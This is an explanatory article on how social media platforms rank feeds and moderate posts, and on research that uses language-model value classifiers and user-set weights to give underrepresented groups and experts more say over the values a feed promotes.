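# Building the values of underrepresented groups and experts into social media ranking and moderation

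## How feeds are ranked and posts are moderated, and where values enter

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) make two kinds of decision about posts. *Feed ranking* orders candidate posts for one user by a score that the system computes for each post. *Content moderation* removes, labels, hides or demotes posts under a set of rules. Machine-learned models make most of these decisions because there are too many posts for people to handle. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on Twitter at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred.

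Feed ranking and post moderation both require someone's idea of what a good feed or a harmful post is. In research on this subject, a *value* is something a person or group considers important and wants to see promoted, such as caring, tradition or fairness. Researchers have been building tools that make the values in a feed explicit and open to change. Some also give more say to experts or to groups whose judgements now count for little.

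### Ranking a feed

X is a convenient example because it has published the code of its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January 2026. The working weights followed on 13 August, according to the Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. X says it draws them from accounts the user follows and from a model that searches the rest of the platform for posts the user might react to. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, the system then attaches extra data to each candidate, drops ineligible ones, scores the rest and sorts them.

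The scoring is the part that matters here. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely this user is to react in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten reactions, among them replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k \, P_k(u,p)$$

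Here $P_k(u,p)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ has reaction $k$ to post $p$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reaction. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights.

Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026), put a like at 0.708 points, a reply between two people who follow each other at 20, and a tap on "not interested" at −55.72. Mick is one user reading the public code with an AI model's help, so the figures deserve some caution. Suppose two posts compete for the top of a user's feed, both from people the user follows and who follow back. One is a holiday photograph, with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". The other is a jab at a politician, with chances of 5%, 3% and 0.4%. The photograph scores 0.20 × 0.708 + 0.01 × 20 − 0.001 × 55.72, or about 0.29. The jab scores 0.41 and ranks first, although the user is four times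 as likely to like the photograph. If the penalty for "not interested" were doubled, the photograph would rank first, with 0.23 to the jab's 0.19.

The user and the posts were the same in both orderings. Someone decided how many likes an annoyance is worth, and that is a judgement about values even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one. The judgement also changes over time. Mick puts the "not interested" penalty at 43.2 points in August and 55.72 in December. In Antipov's headline ratio from August, one copied link was worth forty likes; by Mick's December numbers, it was worth about 28.

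Platforms choose ranking weights to serve an objective. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how platforms test any change to a feed against measures of behaviour that change more slowly, such as how many people open the app each day. They also point out that platforms do not rank by engagement alone. For instance, Facebook surveyed users about particular posts and trained models to demote posts that people would click on but dislike. When users' judgments of posts conflict with usage, however, platforms tend to favour usage. Facebook developed a way to demote posts that its users rated "bad for the world", then cancelled it because people used Facebook less.

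### Moderating posts

Moderation starts from a written rule, such as a ban on hateful insults. The wording determines which groups the rule protects, whether it covers insults to a profession or a political party, and whether it exempts members of a group who reclaim a slur.

The company then pays annotators to read sample posts and label each one as breaking the rule or not. Annotators disagree, so several usually label the same post, and the company merges their answers into one. The standard method is majority vote. The merged label doesn't record how many annotators disagreed or who they were, so a post that split them three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Engineers then train a classifier, a model that assigns a label or score to a post, to reproduce the merged labels, and run it on everything users upload.

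Majority voting can miss a harm that the people it targets unanimously recognise, even when the annotator pool includes them in fair proportion. Suppose every member of a minority recognises a coded insult and nobody else does. The minority makes up 10% of the annotators, and five annotators, drawn at random, label each post. The insult is labelled "harmful" only if at least three of the five belong to the minority, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The classifier therefore learns that the insult is acceptable. Raising the minority's share of the pool to 30% increases the chance to only 16%. If the share stays at 10% but the aggregation rule, which turns many judgements into one decision, is changed so that a single "harmful" vote is enough, the chance rises to 41%. However, that rule also lets one oversensitive or malicious annotator get an innocent post labelled "harmful".

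Selecting annotators and selecting a rule for combining their labels are therefore also value choices. The two interact, so fixing one while ignoring the other may achieve little. A method called jury learning predicts each annotator's label separately instead of merging the labels, and lets the designer choose whose labels decide the outcome.

A classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and the company sets cut-offs. Companies commonly remove posts automatically if they score above a high cut-off, and send the uncertain middle band to human reviewers, who apply the written rule. Users can appeal. Review and appeal catch individual mistakes, but they do little about a coded insult that the classifier scores low. It never reaches a reviewer unless someone reports it, and a reviewer who does not recognise it will probably leave it up.

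Moderation also has a limited reach. Bernstein and colleagues observe that it deals mainly with single violations serious enough to act on. Many posts break no rule but still make a feed better or worse, and the ranking formula determines how prominently they appear.

### Why engagement is not a neutral objective

Engagement means measured reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It can seem like the only ranking objective that imposes nobody's values, since the platform gives people more of what they react to. This view has some basis in economics, where researchers have traditionally trusted what people do (revealed preferences) over what they say in surveys (stated preferences), because survey answers can predict behaviour badly and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

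Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the two kinds of preference differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order. The comparison holds constant whom people follow, which earlier studies often did not do. Without that control, a feed could be angry simply because the user follows angry people.

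Compared with recent posts, the posts selected by engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17). Overall, participants wanted the engagement-ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), but they wanted the political posts that the ranking chose less (by 0.18). The ranking therefore diverged from what participants wanted much more on politics than across the feed as a whole. Participants also reported a little more happiness from the engagement-ranked posts.

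Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X about their own values, using a psychological scale of 19 basic values, and had a language model label the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Among posts from accounts the users followed, the ranking promoted those expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and demoted those expressing caring and dependability.

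They also compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values in the posts, using a correlation that runs from +1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). The average was 0.30 for everything posted by the accounts people followed, so on average people followed accounts that roughly shared their values. It was −0.15 for the posts the algorithm promoted. This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

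Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Arguing with a post would then bring more posts like it into the feed. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. It is not established, because the personal engagement data covered 961 reactions from 149 people and nobody has yet changed the reply weight to see what happens. Both audits also predate the code that X published in 2026, so their numbers describe earlier versions of the ranking.

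Ranking by users' stated preferences also favours some values over others. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty posts by whether the person wanted to see posts like them. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. With so few posts to choose from, the simulation may exaggerate the effect, and much of the problem went away when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts. Even so, switching from clicks to surveys would give some users a more comfortable feed with less of the other side in it.

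Engagement ranking can also benefit minorities. Bernstein and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised groups lack equal access to the general public debate and need spaces of their own to find a voice. Engagement ranking is quite good at gathering such groups because it connects people with whatever they react to, but it is also good at giving their harassers an audience.

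### Value pluralism, and whose judgement counts

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values that can conflict and do not reduce to one. In system design, it means aiming to serve more than one of them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of free expression conflicting with safety, since some users may feel threatened if others can say anything they like. A pluralist holds that both values are real, that no metric could reduce one to the other, and that something of worth is lost whichever one the platform favours.

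People often confuse pluralism with relativism, the view that a value judgement is right or wrong only relative to a culture or a person. Unlike a relativist, who has no common standard for judging a platform's trade-offs, a pluralist can criticise a platform for giving up a great deal of safety for a trivial gain in expression, and claim that the criticism holds for everyone.

A feed is pluralistic when its ranking weighs several values, whatever range of topics it covers. A platform could fill a feed with cooking, football and election news and still select every post for the single objective of holding attention. It could also rank a feed entirely about gardening by weighing accuracy, kindness and enjoyment against one another.

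Conflicts arise between people as well as between values. Researchers in this area most want to add two kinds of participant, underrepresented groups and experts. An *underrepresented group* is one whose judgements have less influence on a system than its numbers or its stake in the outcome would suggest. Numbers and stake can call for very different remedies. If a group makes up 2% of users but receives half of some kind of abuse, a proportional pool of annotators gives it 2% of the influence, which is fair by headcount but arguably quite unfair given how much of the abuse it receives.

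An *expert* is a person whose training or work gives them special knowledge of the matter being judged, such as a clinician on self-harm or a fact-checker on a rumour. The argument for listening to a clinician is that they are more likely to be right, which evidence could disprove. Members of an underrepresented group have a claim to be heard because they live with the result, even if they know nothing that others don't.

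The same people often have both claims, one based on their knowledge and the other on their interests. Asking what would remain if everyone had the same knowledge helps separate the two. If every annotator were told what the coded insult means, the minority would no longer know more about it than the others. Its members would still have an interest in how much abuse the platform tolerates, and the other annotators might still care less about that.

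### Designing around stakeholders' values

*Value-sensitive design* is an approach to building technology in which designers start by identifying the people a design affects, called stakeholders, and finding out what they value. It combines conceptual work, such as defining what "fairness" means in a given setting, with empirical study of the stakeholders and technical work on the system itself. A feed's stakeholders include people who post, the platform, and people who never use the app but live in a society it influences.

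Stray and colleagues applied the approach to recommender systems, software that selects content for people. They merged four existing compilations of values, took the result to a workshop, and ended with about thirty values under headings such as well-being, public discourse, and legal and human rights. Their process illustrates the gap between expertise and representation. Of the 29 participants who described themselves in a survey, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost everyone at the workshop was US-based. The organisers anticipated this and added material from feminist ethics of care and from African philosophical traditions that stress bonds between people. This broadened the ideas considered but not the range of people taking part. Stray and colleagues did the final merging and editing themselves, and they do not present the list as universal.

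In a 2022 preprint of the same work, Stray, Halevy and colleagues argue for starting from values rather than just a list of harms to prevent, because a ranking system has to optimise something. Telling a news feed to avoid falsehoods, for example, does not determine which of a million true stories should come first.

Bernstein and colleagues propose making societal values direct objectives of feed ranking. They argue that the values now in feeds (personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation) concern the individual user, so a system that optimises only for these does not account for effects on society. Social scientists have spent decades developing careful measures of societal concerns such as support for political violence, and a language model can apply such a measure to a post. This makes the model a value classifier, and its output can be added to the sum of predicted reactions with its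 own weight. Platforms already combine many weighted predictions, so they would not need a new kind of machinery.

They acknowledge that a measure is only a stand-in for a value, and that a system that optimises hard for the measure can drift away from the value itself. Promoting one value can also damage another. When Facebook reweighted its feed to encourage conversation between friends, misinformation spread further. In Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of the case, the same team still expect that feeds could improve on several values at once, because so far hardly anyone has modelled those values directly. This is a reasonable bet and compatible with pluralism, since two values that eventually conflict can both have room to improve today. The experiments they cite concern a single goal, reducing animosity between American partisans, so it is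 unclear how much room there is to improve on other values.

One way to avoid the question of who decides on values is to give each user controls to set their own. The team cautions that very few users ever change a default setting, so whoever picks the defaults will choose the values for nearly everyone.

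## Turning written definitions of values into measurements of posts

A feed can favour a value such as caring only if every candidate post has a score for it. Engagement data doesn't provide that score, since people like and share posts for many reasons. Researchers therefore define each value in writing and have a language model rate each post against the definition. This step largely determines whose values a feed can represent, because nobody can assign a weight to a value that has no score.

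### From a survey scale to a prompt

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, worked out how to have a language model apply a social-science measure to posts, as Bernstein and colleagues propose. They rewrite the measure as a prompt (written instructions for the model) and call the result a *societal objective function*.

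The example was anti-democratic attitudes. Political scientists had recently measured these attitudes in a study of 32,059 people, using eight variables: dislike of opposing partisans, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, avoidance of opposing partisans, and biased judgement of politicised facts.

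That scale measures people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues adapted it to measure how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two of the researchers wrote scoring rules and rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023. They scored each post from 1 (no sign of the attitude) to 3 (a strong sign) on each of eight variables, for a total between 8 and 24. On dislike of opposing partisans, for example, a post scored 2 if it contained either partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration", and 3 if it contained both. The emotion factor was not in the original scale; the researchers added it while working through the posts. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

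The researchers then put the same rules into eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals put the test posts in a similar order to the researchers' totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

Agreement was less even across the individual variables. It was weak on support for undemocratic candidates (an alpha of 0.32) and slightly worse than chance on support for undemocratic practices (−0.09). Jia and colleagues point out that both attitudes were very rare, as the researchers had scored 99% of the test posts as 1. But the scoring rule for undemocratic practices probably contributed too. It gives a 2 to any post with name-calling or strong emotion, even if the post supports no undemocratic practice. It gives a 3 only to posts that combine support, name-calling and emotion, and it has no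 score for a post that calmly proposes to ignore an election result. GPT-4 differed from the researchers on 27.5% of the posts for this variable. Because the researchers had given nearly every post a 1, GPT-4 must have scored nearly all of these posts higher.

This could harm people who have good reason to be angry. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be the right response to injustice, and that a model that handles a community's language poorly may misjudge its posts. Adding points for emotion makes the first problem worse, because a furious post about an injustice scores higher than a calm one with the same message.

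They also tested whether ranking by these scores affects readers. In the first experiment, 1,380 American partisans each saw one of six versions of a feed of 60 political posts, or no feed. Some versions used the researchers' own ratings. People whose feed put the most anti-democratic posts at the bottom were about 5 points less hostile to the other party, on a 101-point scale, than people with an engagement-ranked feed (0.25 standard deviations). Replacing those posts with pro-democratic ones reduced hostility by a similar amount (0.20). Hiding the anti-democratic posts behind content warnings had no clear effect on hostility and made people worry about free speech. None of the versions changed support for undemocratic practices. In a second experiment, with 558 people, a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores reduced hostility about as much as one ranked by the researchers' scores (0.25 and 0.27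 standard deviations).

GPT-4's scores were good enough to stand in for the researchers', but it is less clear that the scale itself was needed. In the first experiment, a plain chronological feed did as well as any of the specially ranked feeds, and people who saw no feed were the least hostile. The test feeds were also entirely political, whereas politics makes up about 2% of Facebook posts, according to one estimate that Jia and colleagues cite.

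### Building a library of 78 values

A single concept like this covers very little of what people want from a feed. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a library of values, which they built into a browser extension for X. They started from 145 values in six published lists. Three lists are general: Rokeach's value survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The other three concern online platforms: the values for recommender systems that Stray and colleagues compiled, a survey of Reddit users, and a study of the Chinese platform Weibo.

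Two team members reviewed the values separately, then resolved their differences and kept 111. Each value had to concern the content of a post, which ruled out "control over your recommender". A reader also had to be able to recognise it from a single post, which ruled out "diversity of content", because only a set of posts can be diverse. They also dropped values that depend heavily on the individual reader, such as "personal preferences".

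The second requirement excludes values that describe a whole feed, such as whether it regularly includes posts by disabled people, and these matter a good deal for underrepresented groups. Rating posts one at a time cannot measure such values, so a platform would have to measure them over the whole list of posts it is about to show. Kolluri and colleagues leave feed-level values to future work, partly because a browser extension cannot access all the posts a platform might have shown.

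The distinction is also hard to apply in practice. They give accuracy as an example of a value they dropped because checking it requires facts from outside the post, yet "accuracy (factuality)" is in the final library. A model rating a post's accuracy can use only the post and what it learned in training.

Next they removed references to particular platforms from the definitions and otherwise kept the original wording. The Weibo study had defined "caring for others" in terms of users' replies to tourism marketing. The edited version keeps only the part about expressing concern for other people's health and happiness.

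Some of the definitions this process produced are odd. The library defines "spam, reposts, bots" as commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content, and "offensive, abusive, harassing content or behaviors" as addressing harmful or disrespectful content. If the model applied these definitions literally, a user who turned down the first value would demote complaints about spam, and one who turned down the second would demote criticism of abuse. The model also receives each value's name, which probably moves its ratings closer to the name's ordinary meaning. The validation cannot show which meaning the ratings follow, because the annotators who checked the spam scores read the same definition.

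The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, receives the definitions and a post's text and images. It labels each value 0 (absent or unclear), 1 (weakly present) or 2 (strongly present). The prompt includes an instruction to guess if the model does not know.

The last step was to remove overlapping values. Kolluri and colleagues collected about 480 posts from each of 100 X users' feeds, had the model label them for all 111 values, and drew a sample of 100 posts for each value. They then calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across posts. Whenever the correlation was 0.6 or more, they kept the value that came first in the list and deleted the other. For instance, they kept "cheerful" and deleted "happiness". This left 78 values in the library.

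Two values that usually occur together can still differ in ways that matter to some users. Suppose that in 1,000 posts the model finds "tradition" in 130 and "reverence for ancestors" in 130, with 100 posts containing both. The correlation is 0.73, so the two merge, and if "tradition" comes first, it replaces "reverence for ancestors". The 30 posts that express only reverence for ancestors now score zero on "tradition". If those are the posts in which a small community talks about its own practices, the library no longer measures what that community cares about, while most other users will notice no difference. A sample of 100 users would include about two people from a group that makes up 2% of the platform, far too few for their posts to bring the correlation below the threshold.

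Kolluri and colleagues accept that the procedure may merge values that some people would keep apart. They defend this as a trade-off that spares people from searching through hundreds of near-duplicates, and suggest that people could review the mergers or change the threshold. Review seems the better remedy, because a higher threshold would bring back many harmless duplicates along with the few distinctions worth saving.

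### Schwartz's circle

A library of separate values also doesn't record which of them conflict with each other. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Alexandria in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* and build on a single psychological theory instead.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and that different people rank differently. His 1992 theory had ten values and drew on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A 2012 revision, based on 6,059 people in 10 countries, has 19. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for all people, share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle has four regions:

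- *Openness to change*, which includes independent thought, novelty and pleasure.
- *Self-enhancement*, which includes achievement, power and wealth.
- *Conservation*, which includes security, tradition and obedience to rules.
- *Self-transcendence*, which includes caring, tolerance and protection of nature.

Because the values are related, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put all 19 into one prompt, with their definitions and two posts that the researchers had rated by hand. GPT-4o then scores a post from 0 to 6 on each value. The researchers reworded several of Schwartz's names to help ordinary users, changing "universal concern" to "equality" and "interpersonal conformity" to "respect", and used the new names in the prompt too. The new names are not quite synonyms for the old ones, so a model may well rate a post about equal pay differently for "equality" than for "universal concern".

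A bigger problem is that a post gets 0 on tolerance both when it has nothing to do with tolerance and when it attacks tolerance. If a user asks for more tolerance, tolerant posts will rise, but a hateful post will score the same on that value as a picture of a cat. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring two things. Annotators first judged how far a sentence expresses a value, counting a violation of the value as expressing it, and then judged whether the sentence supports or violates the value. Another option is a scale that runs from the opposite of a value to strong support for it, which *Value Faces* (2026) uses to rate people's conversations. In pilot tests, however, one version of the scale led models to give artificially low ratings to values that had not come up.

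### How accurate the scores are

Both teams checked their classifiers against people, mainly by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the annotators' average:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|m_i-\bar r_i\right|$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score for post $i$ and $\bar r_i$ is the average of the human ratings. For comparison, the researchers calculated how far a single annotator's ratings were from the average of the others.

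| | Alexandria | Schwartz classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Values tested | 12 of 78 | all 19 |
| Posts | 30 per value | 4,562 |
| Annotators per post | 5 | at least 4 |
| Model's error | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Single annotator's error | 0.61 | 1.07 |

Alexandria's model also agreed with the annotators 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present at all. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for "restraint" to 100% for "biological and physiological needs". The model did worse than single annotators on two values: on "restraint" and on "diversity", which the library defines as appreciating and respecting cultural differences. The Schwartz classifier did worse than single annotators on three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

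These good results are easier to achieve than they sound. In the Alexandria test, the model had already labelled two-thirds of the posts as containing the value. Most posts in a real feed do not contain any given value, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the posts the model labels as containing it. False alarms were already common for some values. For example, the annotators judged that about 29% of the posts labelled as showing "knowledgeable people" did not show them.

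Rarity affects the Schwartz result in another way. The human ratings come from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X. Averaged over the 19 values, their ratings were about 1.6 for posts that an automatic screen had picked out for the value being rated, and about 0.7 for other posts. If the screen had picked out one post in eight for a typical value, a classifier that always answered 0 would have an error of about 0.8. That is lower than GPT-4o's 0.95, but such a classifier would be useless for ranking.

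A better test, which gives a different result, is whether the model puts the 19 values in the right order for a post. Epstein and colleagues found that the rank correlation between two people rating the same post averaged 0.201, even after training and a qualifying test. GPT-4o, prompted without worked examples, agreed with a person slightly less, at 0.165. Rank correlation is a harsh measure when most of the scores are zero, as Epstein and colleagues point out, so the comparison means more than the absolute numbers. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) raised its figure to 0.294, higher than both the correlation between two people and the correlation between one person and the average of the others (0.260).

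A fine-tuned model can therefore predict the average reading of a post quite well, but the average may not be the right target. Suppose ten people rate a post for humility, and eight give it 0 while two give it 5. The average is 1. A classifier that predicts 1 has no error against that average, while the ten people's ratings differ from the mean of the others' by 1.78 on average. By this measure the classifier beats the human raters, even though none of them gave the post a 1 and its score is 4 points too low for the two who saw humility in it.

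Raters can disagree about a post without either being mistaken. When a post told of an American football player thanking a fourth-grade teacher, one rater took it to be about gratitude to the people who inspire us, and another about the player's success. For 8 of the 19 values, how much raters cared about a value predicted whether they saw it in posts. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility, pleasure and independent thought. The average rating thus depends on who does the rating, and fine-tuning reinforces this dependence because Epstein and colleagues trained the model on the 600 posts on which raters agreed most. They treat the disagreement as information and also predict each person's own ratings from 25 calibration questions, which raised the correlation to 0.334.

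Both datasets also leave out posts that are hard for outsiders to understand. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out posts that lacked context or were difficult to follow, which removed 37% of the posts. Kolluri and colleagues applied a similar filter before their validation. This is sensible when strangers have to rate the posts, but posts that rely on a community's slang, in-jokes or shared history seem especially likely to be removed, so the published error rates are probably not much use for judging accuracy on those posts.

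### Whose lists these are

The six lists behind Alexandria draw on very different people.

| List | What it rests on | Values in the list | After the filters | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | Literature, Rokeach's own experience, 100 residents of a city, graduate students, a list of 555 trait words | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Maslow | Clinical practice, observation and experiments | 8 | 8 | 4 |
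| Hofstede | Over 100,000 questionnaires from IBM, then about 400 management trainees from 30 countries | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Stray and colleagues | About 40 experts on recommender systems, then workshops | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Reddit | 212 users, in their own words | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 570 posts by tourism organisations and 3,137 replies | 28 | 24 | 23 |

The counts are approximate, since they add up to 146 instead of 145 and the published library puts some values under the wrong list (freedom and equality, which are Rokeach's, appear under Hofstede). Even so, the Reddit list stands out because it is the only one that came from asking ordinary users of a platform what they value there, and the filters removed 20 of its 29 values. They removed none of Hofstede's, although his dimensions were meant for comparing whole countries, so the library scores how far a single post expresses "uncertainty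 avoidance". It also includes a value called "asking for a better deal", which is easier to understand given the tourism organisations.

None of the six lists started from a group that platforms tend to overlook. When Kolluri and colleagues asked people who had used just one of the lists what was missing, 84 answers named a value. Two researchers judged that the full library covered 55 of them. The values it lacked included "queerness", "ally-ship", "cultural values" and the accumulation of great wealth. The count of 55 may be too high. For example, one person had asked for "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values", and the researchers matched this to "equality", "tolerance", "a world of beauty" and "imaginative" without asking the person whether those were adequate.

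Schwartz's theory has a better claim to cover many cultures, since researchers have tested it in dozens of countries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also chose it because its 19 values fit on one screen and the circle shows the trade-offs among them. They concede that it may miss values that are specific to a culture or especially important on social media. Testing the theory in many countries also does not show that the classifier works across cultures. The classifier uses a language model that may lean towards Western values, and the researchers checked it only against American raters.

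Both teams reply that their method does not depend on the list. Kolluri and colleagues say it can use any value system, and they imagine a "marketplace of values" in which communities contribute definitions and other users subscribe to them. They are right on the technical side, since adding a value requires only a name and a definition of a sentence or two, with no new training data. A group that the existing lists overlook could therefore write its own definition instead of waiting for a psychologist to write one.

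A value that a group adds may still be deleted or measured badly. Suppose a group submits "queerness". If the value often occurs in the same posts as "self-expression, authenticity", the merging rule may delete it. If it is kept, five annotators check the classifier's scores. When the group makes up 5% of the annotators, there is a 77% chance that none of the five belongs to it, in which case the classifier passes by matching outsiders' idea of queerness. The obvious fix is to let the group supply the annotators for its own value and veto its merger with another. Kolluri and colleagues leave open who would review new values and who would decide on mergers.

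## Ranking a feed by several weighted values

A system that scores posts on several values needs a rule for combining the scores into one ranking, for example to decide whether a post high on caring comes before one high on achievement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues score posts on Schwartz's 19 values, and Kolluri and colleagues built the Alexandria library of 78 values. Both use a weighted sum of the value scores, much as platforms do with predicted reactions, but the user sets the weights.

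### The scoring rule

Each value gets a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies a post's score on each value by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

$$s_i=\sum_{v} w_v\, r_{i,v}$$

Here $r_{i,v}$ is the score of post $i$ on value $v$, and $w_v$ is the user's weight for that value. The sum is the dot product of the scores and the weights. A positive weight raises posts that express the value, a negative weight lowers them, and a weight of zero leaves the value out. The system then sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest.

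For example, suppose three posts are each scored from 0 to 6 on caring, achievement and tradition. Post A is about neighbours cooking for a sick friend, post B announces a promotion, and post C describes three generations of a family running a village festival. One user wants caring, is tired of boasting and mildly likes tradition, so the weights are 1 for caring, −0.5 for achievement and 0.25 for tradition. Another user mainly wants achievement, so the weights are 0.25 for caring, 1 for achievement and 0 for tradition.

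| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Total for the first user | Total for the second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 6.25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |

Post C, for example, scores 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 for the first user. That user sees the posts in the order A, C, B, and the other user sees them in the order B, C, A.

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. For the first user, one point of caring counts as much as four points of tradition. Setting every slider to 1 produces the same feed as setting them all to 0.25.

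Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose weights over a strict priority list, in which the user's top value always wins. With a priority list, if the user's top value were caring, a post that scored 5 for caring and nothing for any other value would rank above a post that scored 4 for caring and 6 for everything else the user wants. They chose weights because Schwartz holds that people's behaviour depends on trade-offs among all their values.

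Equal weights do not give values equal influence. The prompt for the Schwartz classifier includes a sample post about a women's health research programme, which scores 5 for responsibility, 5 for equality, 4 for caring and 3 for tolerance. If a user gives those four values and tradition a weight of 1 each, that post gets 17 points. A post that expresses tradition as strongly as possible, and no other value, gets 6. A concern that the list splits into several neighbouring values can therefore outweigh a concern with a single entry. This matters for an underrepresented group that gets one value added to an existing list, because that value would compete with concerns that have four or five entries. Merging overlapping values, as Kolluri and colleagues do, reduces the problem but may remove the group's value.

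### Where the weights come from

A questionnaire is the most laborious source of weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a standard one with 57 questions about what matters to a person. Answering it requires no understanding of ranking, but what people value in life may not be what they want to read about on X. In a separate study, 13 people thought aloud while setting the sliders. One of them cared about preserving nature but turned that value down, expecting people on X to "amplify the worst part of it". Among 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire results. The results would therefore be reasonable initial settings but poor final ones.

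Sliders let people say directly what they want, but people then have to guess how an abstract value will change their feed. Several of the 13 participants thought in topics instead. One raised "achievement" to get posts about AI and also got a motivational speaker, whom he liked. Finding the right slider among 78 values also takes work, so Alexandria starts with five values chosen to span the library, then suggests ten more that resemble the user's first choices. This saves effort, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the initial five may influence which values people go on to explore.

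Inferring weights from past behaviour requires no effort from the user, but like ranking by engagement, it can miss what users say they value. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When these participants put together a feed for a fictional person, they favoured accuracy and diversity but balanced them against entertainment and relevance, adjusting the balance to the person's social situation. Weights learned from the participants' clicks would have missed both the preference for accuracy and these adjustments. The study does not show how common this gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one.

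Users can also describe the feed they want in words instead of numbers. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview people about a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. The interview covers the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities its posts should have. The user marks each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then writes a detailed specification, which the system uses to discard irrelevant posts and rate the rest from 0 to 1. The specification can include conditions that sliders can't express, such as allowing an urgent tone only when the evidence is strong.

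All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with a list of things to consider.

| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written, with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The questions evidently helped in a way that general advice did not. The interview took longer than writing, but people reported no more mental effort and slightly less frustration. However, it made some feeds too narrow. Participants who preferred their first feed often complained of repetition, and one who had asked for Star Wars got unrelated posts. Popowski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a shortage of suitable posts, since the system had only 20,000 to choose from. The study compared two custom feeds with each other,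 so it does not show that people would prefer either one to a platform's usual feed.

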